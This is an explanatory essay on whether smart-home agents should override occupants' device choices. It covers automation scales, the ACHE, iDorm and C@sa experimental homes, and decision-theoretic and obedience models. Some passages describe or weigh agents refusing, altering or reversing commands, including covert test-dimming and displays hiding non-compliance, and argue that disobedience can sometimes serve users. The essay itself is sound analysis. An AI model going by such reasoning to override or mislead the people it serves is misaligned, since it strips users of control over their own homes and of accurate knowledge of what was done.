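# Whether intelligent agents in the home should be allowed to override their users' decisions about household devices

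## Mediating agents in the home, and what counts as overriding a user

A mediating agent is software that sits between a person and the devices in a home. It interprets what the person does or says and sends commands to the heating, lights, locks and appliances. Examples include a thermostat that learns a household's habits and a voice assistant that turns a spoken request into a signal to a lamp. Such an agent can also refuse a request, delay it, change it or undo it afterwards, and the people who build, study and live with these systems disagree about when it should.

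Mediating agents belong to the larger idea of ambient intelligence, in which surroundings fitted with networked sensors and devices recognise people and adapt to them, often without waiting for a request. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began work in 1988 on what he called ubiquitous computing, in which people would use hundreds of small linked computers while hardly noticing them. The term "ambient intelligence" came from work for the electronics company Philips in the late 1990s. The European Commission's Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG) then made the idea a theme of European research policy. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, puts the budget of the research programme that adopted it at €3.6 billion over four years.

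*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, compiled for ISTAG by Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), contains four short stories about ordinary people, one of which features a mediating agent. Dimitrios, who works for a food company, wears a device that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice. When his wife calls during his coffee break, the device talks to her and tries to put her off. It alerts him only after further analysis leads it to classify the call as urgent. He did part of the programming himself at the start and meant to update it periodically, but never did. The story presents this as a convenience, but the device also delayed this call without Dimitrios asking it to, based on outdated instructions.

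Early writers differed on how freely such an agent should act. Punie describes software agents as executing tasks "on their own authority", within terms first set by users or by the software's own learning. Augusto, in *Ambient Intelligence*, asks for more restraint, saying the system should behave like a trained nurse, who helps when needed and otherwise holds back. Neither could draw on experience of ambient intelligence homes in wide use. *AmI Innovation Narrative* cites ISTAG's own 2003 advice to treat ambient intelligence as an "imagined concept", and a 2010 review by José and colleagues, which found that much of the research effort still went into building the technology, very often from scratch.

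### Between the switch and the lamp

Pressing an ordinary wall switch closes a contact, which lets current flow and lights the lamp. A blown bulb can keep the lamp from lighting, but nothing in the circuit evaluates the request. When a switch is connected to software instead, pressing it sends a message, and a program determines what happens next.

Augusto describes an ambient-intelligence system as a triplet ⟨E, IC, I⟩. E is the environment, such as a house. I is the set of interactors, which in his example are a person, a cat and a floor-cleaning robot. IC, the interaction constraints, connects the two and consists of sensors, actuators, contexts of interest and interaction rules. A pull-cord switch is a sensor, like a smoke detector. Taps, the cooker and the television are actuators, since the system can turn them on and off without human help. A context is a condition that the system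 monitors, such as a cooker left on for more than ten minutes with nobody in the kitchen, and the rules specify what happens when that condition is met. The system therefore treats a person's use of the switch as one sensor reading among many, with no special status unless somebody writes a rule that gives it one.

The software can change the outcome at several points. It has to register the press, and it may discard one from a child's account. It has to work out which lamp the person means and how bright it should be. Language models that translate speech into commands add mistakes at this step. *Trail* (2026) reports that in a test home with four devices, one model produced a command for a bedroom air conditioner that the home did not have. The rules then compare the request with other readings, such as the hour, the price of electricity or who is in the room, and the software chooses a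 command and when to send it. The rules keep running after the lamp is lit. Augusto describes a light with a movement sensor that turns off while someone sits still reading, because the system treats absence of movement as absence of the person.

An agent overrides a user when it refuses, delays, alters or reverses a choice the user has made about a device. The phantom air conditioner was a wrong outcome but not an override, because the model never identified a workable choice to set aside. The dark room is harder to classify because it depends on how the lamp was switched on. If a sensor did it, the reader had made no choice to override, but if she did it herself, the system reversed her choice because it misjudged where she was.

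### One setpoint, five overrides

Suppose a user raises the thermostat's setpoint, or target temperature, to 23 °C on a winter evening, but the agent's rules favour 20 °C.

The agent can refuse. The setpoint stays at 20 °C whatever the user presses, perhaps with a message giving the reason, perhaps with none.

A mediating agent can delay a user's request, for example by accepting 23 °C but starting to heat at nine o'clock instead of seven. The user may be on the way to bed by nine, so a long enough delay amounts to a refusal. Asking the user a question is usually milder, because the choice can go through once the user answers. The assistant in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for smart-home software, has instructions to act directly when the context points to a single workable command and to ask for clarification in one sentence when a request has several reasonable readings.

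An agent alters a command when, for example, the user asks for 23 °C and it heats the house to 21.5 °C. If the display shows 21.5, the user can see the compromise and object to it, but if it shows 23, the user wrongly believes the agent has complied and has no reason to object.

The agent can also carry out the command in full and reverse it later, setting the temperature to 23 °C and then returning it to 20 °C after an hour, when the user has left the room or fallen asleep. Because the user got 23 °C for a while, the later change is harder to connect with the command.

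The fifth form of override is acting unasked against a known wish. The user gives no command that evening, but the agent has a record that she wants 23 °C on winter evenings and lowers the heating to 20 °C anyway. Without the known wish, there would be no override. A thermostat that turns down the heating in an empty house, with no sign that anyone objects, is merely automatic, and proactive computing, the design of systems that act ahead of any request, relies on this sort of behaviour. It is harder to decide whether a wish counts as known when the agent has inferred it from a month of evenings on which the user happened to turn the dial up than when she has typed it in.

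In a user override, by contrast, the user cancels what the agent is about to do or reverses what it has done. This is what engineers usually mean by a manual override. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (2025), a study of household automation, treats a manual override as a way to restore the user's control, not just an off switch, and names interruptibility and reversibility as fundamental requirements.

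An agent and a user can repeatedly override each other. Suppose the user sets the thermostat to 23 °C, the agent lowers it to 20 °C, the user turns it back up, and an hour later the agent lowers it again. The user can undo each change, but if she gives up first, the house spends the night at 20 °C. A working dial therefore does not guarantee her the last word, which is the power to settle a disagreement so that the other side cannot undo it.

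### Whose interest, and what the user can undo

A user who finds a room cooler than she chose cannot tell from the temperature whose interests the agent is serving. It may hold the house at 20 °C for her own sake, because its makers think a cool bedroom is healthier or because she spends too much on gas. Critics call this technology paternalism if she has not agreed to it. The agent may also act for another occupant who cannot sleep in the heat, for a company, such as an electricity supplier that wants to buy less power at the evening peak, or for the public, which depends on a stable grid. These interests can overlap, since using less electricity at the peak can save the supplier money, relieve the grid and slightly lower the user's bill. A supplier that writes such a rule has a strong reason to advertise the lower bill.

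Whether the user can undo an override is a separate matter. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the interlock on self-cleaning ovens, which keeps the door shut above 600 °F (about 315 °C). The lock needs no intelligence to protect the user, and few people would want a button that defeats it, because the burn would be immediate and severe. A living room at 23 °C poses no such danger. Shneiderman adds that poorly designed interlocks, such as those that lock car doors too often, annoy people.

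Undoing an agent's decision also doesn't reverse the effects it has already had. A user who finds at midnight that the heating has been set to 20 °C since eight can restore the setpoint, but has already spent the evening colder than they wanted. The harm may be more serious with a lock, because a correction the next morning does little for someone the agent has kept outside in the cold.

What a user can do about an override also depends on how the system is set up. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 documented incidents and found that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on the arrangement under which it runs, not only on the underlying model. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, all of which occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent took the lead, though in different forms.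 The incidents came from two public repositories, and the paper's opening cases concern a chatbot, a deleted database and a cloud outage, so the finding applies to thermostats largely by analogy. The analogy is close on one point, because the same heating software can announce a change ten minutes ahead and offer a cancel button, or make the change silently, and the difference may be a setting.

### The levels-of-automation scale

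Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a much-cited scale for how much a machine does by itself. They drew it up while studying remotely operated underwater equipment, and its ten levels run from fully manual work to full autonomy. They had neither fully autonomous robots for the work nor the understanding to build them, so they proposed the scale as a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the shortened version that most later writers use. The table below paraphrases that version and applies it to the heating.

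| Level | What the computer does | The user wants 23 °C, the agent's rules favour 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user turns a valve by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The app lists every setpoint |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The app lists 19, 20 and 21 °C: a refusal by omission |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The app suggests 20 °C; the user sets 23 °C |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The heating drops only after the user agrees |
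| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A notice gives ten minutes to object: a reversal if the user misses it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent delays, alters, reverses or acts unasked, and sends a message |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | The same four forms, visible only to a user who checks |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it so decides | The same four forms, with a message only when the agent's rules call for one |
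| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The setpoint stays at 20 °C whatever the user presses: a refusal |

Overriding fits the scale only roughly. A machine can override the person at level 3 by filtering the options, even though up to level 5 it does nothing without the person's approval. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when a machine does this and the person has no other way to know the options. An app whose list stops at 21 °C has refused 23 °C before the user opens it. Refusal belongs at level 10 only when it is final. An agent that declines 23 °C, explains why and gives way to a second request has no obvious place on the scale. Acting unasked also fits poorly because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, the levels assume that the person starts the activity and then supervises it.

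Some of the trouble comes from using the scale for more than it was meant to do. Johnson and colleagues note that the original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", whereas a heating system takes many such steps overnight. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, explains that the levels in the 1978 report were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and were never intended as design guidance. Shneiderman's more basic objection is that a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He plots them on separate axes, where both can be high. A thermostat that works out the week's schedule by itself but lets the user override it immediately and permanently by turning the dial would score high on both.

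Even two axes do not show whose interest the action serves. An agent that lowers the setpoint to 20 °C and sends a message is at level 7 whether the rule protects the user's health or the supplier's profit margin.

The scale also does not record whether the user agreed beforehand. Suppose she told the agent in October never to heat above 20 °C, and in January she asks for 23 °C. If the agent keeps to 20 °C, it overrides her January choice on the authority of her October one. This is delegation, because she handed the decision over within limits she stated herself. A landlord's rule could produce the same temperature without her having delegated anything. But earlier agreement does not settle everything, as Dimitrios's neglected settings suggest, and someone has to decide whether the October or the January choice counts.

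Most of these difficulties concern who should have the final say when a user and an agent disagree, over which devices, and on what grounds. The answer for a hot oven door may not apply to a thermostat. Few of the difficulties are objections to automation itself, since a household that is content with its agent can be heavily automated without conflict.

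## How experimental smart homes learned from users who disagreed with them

An agent can avoid conflict with a household only if it knows what the occupants want, and few people will write that out. From the 1990s onwards, researchers building experimental homes had the software watch the occupants and infer their wishes from what they did. The philosopher Philip Brey argues that such inferences will often be wrong. The researchers also expected mistakes, and they learned most when an occupant undid something the system had done.

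Systems in Colorado, Essex and Bari used users' corrections differently. The Colorado house counted a correction as a penalty, and the Essex room turned it into a rule. The Bari design made the agent's freedom depend on what the user had delegated, so a correction could also mean that she wanted to make a decision herself again.

### A price on discomfort

*The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes ACHE (adaptive control of home environments), a system in a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado. A 1992 renovation added nearly five miles of low-voltage wiring to the building to collect sensor readings. Mozer objected that somebody had to program existing home automation. People struggled even with setback thermostats, which hold different temperatures at different times of day, and hiring professionals was expensive. He wanted a house that would program itself by observing the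 people in it.

Sensors in each room reported the state of the lights, fans, doors and windows, the thermostat setting, the temperature, the light level, sound and movement. ACHE also received the outdoor temperature, the amount of sunlight, the flow of hot water and the cost of gas and electricity. None of the inputs Mozer listed identified the person in the room. ACHE could control 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, the water heater, the gas furnace and two electric space heaters.

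The software first estimated which rooms were occupied. An occupied room kept that status without movement until a sensor detected movement in an adjoining room that had been empty, so the lights would not go out on someone reading quietly. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, then made forecasts, such as the demand for hot water or the chance that someone would enter a room in the next few seconds. One component used the forecasts to choose a target for the light or temperature, and another chose the devices to reach it. Mozer separated the two so that only the component that chose targets would have to relearn if the occupants' tastes changed.

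ACHE had two goals that pulled against each other. For comfort alone, it could have held the house at 70 °F (21 °C) all day, and for economy alone, it could have turned everything off. Mozer combined them in a single quantity for the system to minimise, the expected average cost J:

J = E [ lim K→∞ (1/K) Σ ( d(x_t) + e(u_t) ) ]

The sum runs over the K time steps from the present. The state of the house at time t is x_t, and d(x_t) is the cost of any discomfort in that state. The control decision is u_t, and e(u_t) is the cost of the energy it uses. E is the expected value, used because the occupants' future behavior is uncertain.

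Energy already has a price, but Mozer had to derive one for discomfort from the occupants' manual adjustments. Changing the thermostat or lights by hand showed that an occupant was dissatisfied with ACHE's setting, and Mozer used a "misery-to-dollars" factor to convert that dissatisfaction into money. He explored setting the factor either by estimating the productivity the occupants lost when ACHE ignored their wishes or by adjusting it over several months according to how much they were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

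Mozer considered and rejected supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce examples of the right answer. It would have treated the occupant's chosen temperature as the right answer and ignored energy use. ACHE instead weighs the occupant's choice against the cost of energy, so a large enough saving can outweigh it.

Suppose a bright setting uses 2 cents more electricity an evening than a dim one, and the conversion factor counts each correction as 5 cents. If the occupant turns the dim light up every evening, starting dim costs 7 cents an evening (5 for the correction and 2 for the extra electricity), so starting bright is cheaper at 2 cents. If she turns it up only one evening in five, starting dim costs 1.4 cents on average and is the cheaper choice. Unless the agent can predict which evening she will object, its best policy is then to start dim every time and let her correct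 it. She can turn the light up whenever she wants, but the agent may still start dim the next evening.

ACHE's lighting controller found its settings by trial. The first time someone entered a room, it left the light off, on the assumption that the person had no preference. If she turned the light on, the controller recorded a discomfort penalty for darkness and next time set the light to its lowest brightness. If she turned that up, it used a higher level the time after. Mozer says that three or four rounds were enough to find the lowest brightness the occupant would accept.

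From time to time, ACHE also set the lights below the brightness it currently rated best to see whether the occupant objected, which Mozer calls "testing" the inhabitant. If the occupant did not complain, the software raised its rating of the dimmer setting, which would eventually become the new best. By the definition used here, such a test is an agent override, since the software acts unasked against a wish it has already inferred. The override is mild, because the occupant can reverse it at the switch. But the tests only lower the light, so someone who adapts a little each time could end up living in a dimmer house than she would have chosen at the start.

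Mozer had evaluated the heating controller only in simulation, although he used real records of occupancy and outdoor temperature. It produced a lower total of discomfort and energy costs than three alternative policies, across a range of prices for discomfort and degrees of irregularity in the occupants' movements. The lighting controller was running in the house, but he illustrated it with a sample scenario and gave no figures for comfort or savings. He insisted that such systems had to be proven in real homes, and said the main open question was whether people's behaviour is regular enough to learn from. He expected that it was, because even weak patterns help. For example, someone who is not home at 3 a.m. is unlikely to be home at 4.

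### Corrections that become rules

Hagras, Callaghan and colleagues (2004), a rival group, later credited Mozer's house with a significant energy saving in *Creating an Ambient-Intelligence Environment Using Embedded Agents*, but noted that this sometimes made the occupant less comfortable. Their own system followed a different principle, "the user is king". Their agent always carried out an instruction at once unless safety was at stake, even if doing so used more energy.

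The iDorm, short for intelligent dormitory, was a room at the University of Essex that looked like an ordinary study bedroom, with most of its sensors and wiring hidden in the furniture, walls and ceiling. Its agent read 11 inputs: the time, the light and temperature indoors and out, whether the window was open, whether someone was on the bed or the desk chair, and whether the user was working, listening to music or watching video on the computer. It controlled a heater, a cooling fan, the blind, four dimmable spotlights and two lamps. It identified the user by an electronic key about the size of a penny.

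When the user asked for a lamp through a handheld computer, the request went to the agent, which recorded the room's state, made or adjusted a rule, and sent the "switch on" message to the lamp. Because the agent's message switched the lamp on, the user's authority depended on how the researchers had programmed the agent. They had also programmed some rules that the agent did not learn from anyone. Safety rules kept conditions within safe limits, emergency rules could open the doors and shut off the main heating and lighting, and economy rules turned the heating and lights down in an empty room. A coordinator combined these with the learned comfort rules, which is an early example of ranking commands before they reach a device.

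The comfort rules used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A room might count as dark to degree 0.6, for example. Suppose one rule says that if the room is dark and the user is at the desk, the spotlight above the computer should be at 80 per cent, while another says that if it is late and the user is at the desk, 40 per cent is enough. The agent multiplies the degrees of truth of each rule's conditions to get that rule's strength, w. It then takes a weighted average of the recommended settings, y:

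output = Σ (w × y) / Σ w

If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.2, the spotlight goes to (0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 40) / 0.8, or 70 per cent. The method changes the brightness smoothly as evening comes on, with no sudden jump at a set hour.

The agent began by monitoring each new user and drawing up its first rules. This period lasted 30 minutes in the experiment. Hagras and colleagues suggest a longer period for a care home, where the first rules should be as complete as possible, and a short one for a hotel. The agent filled gaps in these rules with rules from the previous occupant who had behaved most similarly.

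After that half hour, the agent updated its rules almost immediately when a user corrected it. A manual change sent it briefly back into monitoring, where it found every rule that had contributed to the unwanted setting, however weakly, and replaced each rule's recommendation with one based on what the user had just done. If the user in the example turned the spotlight up to full, both rules would now recommend full brightness, even the late-evening rule, which had contributed only a quarter of the weight.

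Memory was also a constraint. A complete set of comfort rules would have had 62,208 entries, but the agent's small computer could hold only 450. When it ran out of room, a component named the Rule Assassin kept the most frequently used rules, breaking ties in favour of those used more recently. A preference that mattered only twice a year would therefore be among the first discarded, though a separate hard disk could store the discarded rules.

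One user lived in the room for five and a half days (132 hours). He used the handheld computer to change the room whenever he disliked its state, and the researchers kept a journal of his decisions. Every five minutes, a program logged how many rules the agent had learned. The agent learned 128 rules in the first nine hours, when it was still making many wrong guesses, and learned far more slowly after the first day. The count jumped between hours 60 and 72, which the researchers attribute to new activities, then stayed flat, ending at 280.

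Hagras and colleagues took the flat final stretch of the rule count as a sign that the user was generally satisfied. They also compared the rules with the journal to check that the agent had learned the behaviour the user intended, which is better evidence than the count alone. The trial shows that a few hundred rules can cover one person's week in one room, which nobody knew before. But it had no ordinary room for comparison, and it lasted less than a week, which is too short to show much about how the rules cope with a change of season or job.

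*An Intelligent Fuzzy Agent Approach for Realising Ambient Intelligence* (Doctor, Hagras and Callaghan, 2005) describes a second Essex system, which was slower to take over. Its agent recorded the user's actions for three days of a five-day stay before controlling anything. It also took a snapshot at each manual change, but it built its rules from the accumulated record. The user could still override it at any time. The longer wait meant fewer decisions based on a single afternoon, but the occupant had to operate everything himself for those three days.

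### A butler that waits for delegation

*Agent-Based Home Simulation and Control* (De Carolis, Cozzolongo and colleagues, 2005) describes C@sa, a University of Bari system that divided the work among several agents. Each operator agent handled one sensor or device. Supervisor agents coordinated operators throughout the house that contributed to a service, such as comfort, security or entertainment. The comfort supervisor could combine blue light, dry air at 24 °C and a smell of sea breeze in one decision. Interactor agents handled communication with people, who could command a device directly, delegate a task to a house assistant such as a virtual butler, or simply act and let the sensors detect what they did.

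A supervisor chose its actions with an influence diagram, a network that links the available actions, the facts the agent is unsure of, and the value of each outcome to the user. On a hot, humid day, the comfort supervisor might infer from the indoor conditions and the user's heart rate that she was uncomfortable. It would then compare opening the window with turning on the air conditioning. If the air outside was worse, opening the window would score badly. The agent could also look up her age and her attitude to the environment in her profile, and these could change the result.

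C@sa relied less on any single correction than the iDorm did. It collected the user's actions and changed the tables behind the influence diagram only when several actions of the same kind, in the same context and for the same service, made up a significant share of all interactions. De Carolis and colleagues were still working out how much weight each type of action should carry.

The following year, *A Butler Agent for Personalized House Control* (De Carolis, Cozzolongo and Pizzutilo, 2006) added the Butler Interactor Agent, which mediated between the user and the agents that ran the devices. Like the other systems, it learned the user's preferences by observation, but it also adjusted its autonomy to how much the user had delegated to it. This is a form of adjustable autonomy, in which an agent can be allowed to do more or less without asking. The butler let the user make the final choice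 on critical decisions.

When a user has delegated a decision to an agent, correcting the agent can mean two things. A user who changes the agent's heating setting three nights in a row may dislike the temperature, in which case the agent should choose a different one. She may instead want to control the heating herself again, and then even the right temperature would be unwelcome. ACHE's cost and the iDorm's rules could represent only dislike of the setting. An agent that tracks which decisions the user wants to delegate can also respond to her wish for control, by asking more often or leaving the heating alone.

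The butler is meant to give users the last word on critical decisions, so their control depends on which decisions it classes as critical. A later study of household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), gives some reason to classify decisions by risk. People's preference for robots that put the user's control first was significantly stronger in high-risk tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Their trust in an outside operator also affected their preferences. If decisions were classified by risk, those about a door lock or a gas hob would count as critical. Those about a reading lamp would not, though those about a lamp at the top of the stairs might.

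The Bari group had much less evidence than the Essex group that its approach worked for someone living with it. C@sa ran in a three-dimensional simulation intended to help architects test ideas for intelligent houses. Cavone, De Carolis and colleagues (2012) developed the butler further, so that it inferred a user's goals and chose a sequence of services to meet them. They illustrate it with a fictional user, Jim, a bored 73-year-old with a fever, whose house recommends a film, suggests sushi for dinner and helps him pick a medicine. They call the work preliminary and list evaluation among their future plans. The idea that corrections carry information about delegation is sensible, but these trials did not test it.

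### Exceptions, guests and people who give up

In a hypothetical home, each agent normally sets a reading lamp to half brightness in the evening. One night the occupant turns it up to full to look for a dropped earring.

When a user turns up a lamp that ACHE has set to half brightness, ACHE records a discomfort cost for that setting and chooses a higher level the next evening. If she only wanted more light that once, ACHE's tests of lower settings should correct the mistake over time. Correction would be harder if she had dimmed the lamp because of a headache. Because the dim setting also costs less to run, she would probably have to object before she got her usual light back.

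Suppose a user turns her lamp up fully one evening to look for an earring. The iDorm agent rewrites every rule that had helped set the lamp, and the next evening it lights the room fully. She turns the lamp down, and the agent rewrites the rules again. The first rewrite may also have changed what the agent does in other situations that share those rules.

C@sa's tables would not change, because one action falls short of the required share. That caution is a drawback when the occupant really has changed her mind. If the threshold amounted to ten corrections, the agent would act against her wishes on ten evenings before it adapted, and she would have to adjust the lamp each time. The butler could also wrongly interpret the correction as a wish to take back control, and start asking permission to use a lamp she was happy to leave to it.

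Cavone and colleagues call learning from users' disagreement an open problem. When a user undoes an action, the system has to work out whether she is making an exception or its model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the sensors may have missed a change in the situation, the system may have operated a device in the wrong way, or it may have misjudged what she wanted. Each error requires a different part of the system to learn, so an agent that corrects the wrong part may spoil a good rule and keep the bad one.

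A guest's corrections cause a different error, because they are genuine but don't reflect the host's preferences. Suppose a guest turns the lamp up every evening for a week. ACHE has no sensor that tells people apart, so it counts her discomfort against the household's settings and keeps lighting the room for her after she has left. The iDorm can distinguish her from the host if she has her own key. If she borrows the host's handheld computer while the host's key is active, the agent adds her preferences to the host's rules. Seven evenings might also be enough to pass C@sa's threshold, and the butler would need a rule for whether a guest can withdraw a delegation that the host gave.

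The hardest case for all of these systems is a user who disagrees but no longer corrects them. An occupant who finds half brightness too dim might turn the lamp up many times and eventually stop bothering. ACHE then records no discomfort and may try a still lower setting. The iDorm agent stops making rules, which its designers counted as success. C@sa has no new actions to update its tables with, and the butler may treat her silence as continued delegation.

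The same doubt applies to a larger reported success, the MavHome project at the University of Texas at Arlington. *Ambient Intelligence: A Survey* (Sadri, 2011) describes how its software treated an occupant's immediate reversal of an automatic action as negative reinforcement. MavHome cut manual interactions by between 72 and 76 per cent in a workplace and in a student's apartment. This saved the occupants substantial effort if the automatic settings were good, but interactions would also have fallen if people had given up correcting settings they disliked. Because the software learned from immediate reversals, someone who sat in the dark for ten minutes before turning on a light might not have been counted as objecting.

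The agent could resolve some of these doubts by asking the occupant whether tonight was an exception, or by checking every few weeks whether the light still suited them. Cavone and colleagues suggest that the interactor agent, which can already hold a conversation with the user, could be used to find out what went wrong. But at Essex, Hagras and colleagues designed their learning method to avoid direct interaction with the user, and Doctor and colleagues listed it as a merit that the occupant was unaware of the agent's presence. People who do not know that an agent is learning from their corrections have no reason to tell it when one of them is an exception.

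## When disobeying an instruction serves the user better

An agent that has learned a household's habits will sometimes receive a command that does not fit them. The user may have changed her mind, or she may have made a mistake. The case for override rests on the second possibility, because a user who has made a mistake could be better off if the agent did something else. A better-known argument for letting household software act by itself only partly supports override.

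David Tennenhouse ran the information technology office of the American defence research agency DARPA before joining Intel. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) argued that people would have to leave the loop of command and response and move "above" it, where they would supervise and set policy. He estimated that about 150 million of that year's eight billion or more new computing devices would be laptops, desktops and servers, and that most of the rest would sit inside other objects. He looked ahead to a time when networked computers would outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one, too many for people to attend to each of them. Some would also have to react faster than a person can, as antilock brakes already did.

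*Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) describes delegating decisions to intelligent agents as gaining control by giving it away. Someone who no longer makes decisions for many minor devices can concentrate on the few things she cares about.

This is a good argument for delegation, and it applies to most household devices most of the time, since a user has no opinion about the majority of valves and sensors. But a user who has just set the thermostat to 23 °C has already given it the attention that the agent was supposed to save her. Ignoring her choice doesn't save that attention, and she may have to set the temperature again. Tennenhouse does not discuss acting against an explicit choice, and he excludes questions of delegation, safety and accountability from the scope of his article.

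His point about speed comes closer. Antilock brakes release and reapply the pressure while the driver holds the pedal down, which counts here as altering the driver's command. The driver has little reason to object, because she wanted to stop and the car stops under better control. A household agent needs a similar justification, such as having information the user lacks or being better than she is at picking what she would prefer. It also has to be right often enough to make up for the times it is wrong.

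### Obey, override or ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, describes how software can weigh that risk. His example, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

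LookOut offered a service nobody had requested, so it never countermanded anyone. The reasoning carries over to overrides with four quantities. Let p be the chance that a command is a mistake, L the loss if the agent obeys a mistaken command, K the cost of overriding a sound one, and q the cost of asking. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- obey: pL
- override: (1 − p)K
- ask: q

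Overriding is cheaper than obeying when (1 − p)K is less than pL, which rearranges to

p > K / (K + L)

Asking the user is best when q is smaller than both of the other losses. K is hard to measure because it has to include the user's loss of control over her own home as well as the inconvenience.

In a hypothetical case, one command in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector flags 95 per cent of hazardous commands but also 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it flags 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and 4,995 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged commands, or about 1.9 per cent, are therefore hazardous, even though the detector sounds very accurate.

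The table applies that 1.9 per cent to an oven and a thermostat, again with invented costs.

| | Oven | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from obeying a mistake (L) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cost of overriding a sound command (K) | 5 | 2 |
| Overriding beats obeying when p is above | 0.5% | 67% |
| Expected cost of obeying after an alarm | 18.7 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost of overriding after an alarm | 4.9 | 1.96 |
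| Cost of asking (q) | 1 | 1 |
| Cheapest choice | Ask | Obey |

Although the agent is equally unsure about both commands, it should carry out the thermostat command and question the other one. With the values assumed here, asking about the thermostat is never worthwhile, because the question is as bad for the user as the worst mistake it could prevent.

Asking is best for the oven only if somebody can answer in time. If the user has left the house and does not respond, the agent has to choose between obeying and overriding, and 1.9 per cent is well above the 0.5 per cent threshold. When a user did not respond, LookOut treated the silence as a no, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was harmless with a calendar, but an oven agent that did the same would leave the oven on, which is the worst choice in the table.

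The table's figures also hold only if the user answers correctly. She will get roughly 53 false alarms for every real one, and people in that position are likely to start pressing "yes" without reading. If she presses "yes" for a fraction r of the real hazards, the expected loss from asking is q + prL. With the oven's numbers, overriding has the lower expected loss once r exceeds about 21 per cent. A better detector would help more than a better question, because the agent would have to ask less often.

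Horvitz points out that the harm from a wrong decision also depends on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm to someone deep in another task, so the agent should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to act does more harm, so the agent can act with less certainty. LookOut let users assign their own values to the outcomes or directly set how sure the agent had to be before asking and before acting. In a house, the threshold for acting would presumably be much higher at three in the morning than at dinner.

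*Preserving Sense of Agency* found that people want more control in high-risk tasks, which conflicts with the rule. A large L lowers the threshold for overriding, so the agent would take over in the tasks where people most want to stay in charge. Perhaps K rises with L, because people mind losing control more when more is at stake. Asking the user first eases the conflict when the user can be reached.

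### When people give bad orders

To apply the rule, the agent needs a value for p. A smoke or gas sensor can supply one for some hazards, but nothing in the room can detect a mistaken thermostat setting. A setting is mistaken if the user would prefer a different one, and the agent can estimate the chance of that only from her past choices.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an agent that makes such estimates can serve a person better than one that does as it is told. In the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either takes it or chooses another. Each action has features, which for heating might include warmth, noise and cost. The person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of action a and θ lists their weights. The robot has to work out the weights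 from the person's orders.

The person also makes mistakes. In the model's usual form, she gives order a with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)/β). When β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action. As β grows, her orders become more random, though serious mistakes stay rarer than minor ones.

Milli and colleagues measure what the robot adds by its "autonomy advantage":

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

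R is the person's satisfaction and E is the average over all the possibilities. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so it can never do better than the person's own decisions. Any single order might be a mistake, but the weights stay the same across orders, so the robot can estimate them more reliably from a long series of orders than from the latest one. The paper proves that a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights, given everything it has observed, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake.

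The robot gains this advantage by disobeying some orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only those that were the best choice anyway. More erratic people eventually gained more from the robot, but it took longer to learn their preferences because it could infer less from their orders.

A user who comes home cold might set the thermostat to 26 °C because she thinks the house will warm up faster. With ordinary on-off heating it won't, and forty minutes later she turns it down to 21. An agent that has seen this twenty times could set it to 21 at the start and spare her an overheated room. But her mistake is systematic, and the model in the paper treats mistakes as random. An agent that looked only at what she asks for when she walks in would conclude that she likes 26 °C. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that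 real people's mistakes are not random in this way, and they call for work on other models of human error.

The result also depends on whether the agent's list of features includes what the user cares about. Suppose an agent describes a reading lamp only by its brightness, scored −1 for dim, 0 for half and +1 for full. Full comes out best if the user likes brightness, and dim comes out best if she dislikes it. Half brightness can only tie with the other settings, and only if she is indifferent to all three. The agent therefore treats every request for half brightness as a mistake, however often she repeats it, and picks dim or full instead. Adding a second feature, such as the glare that only the full setting produces, would let the agent represent a user who wants some light but not full brightness.

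Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Robots whose model of the person's preferences lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and sometimes served the person worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient robot. The paper therefore advises designers to risk including too many features rather than too few.

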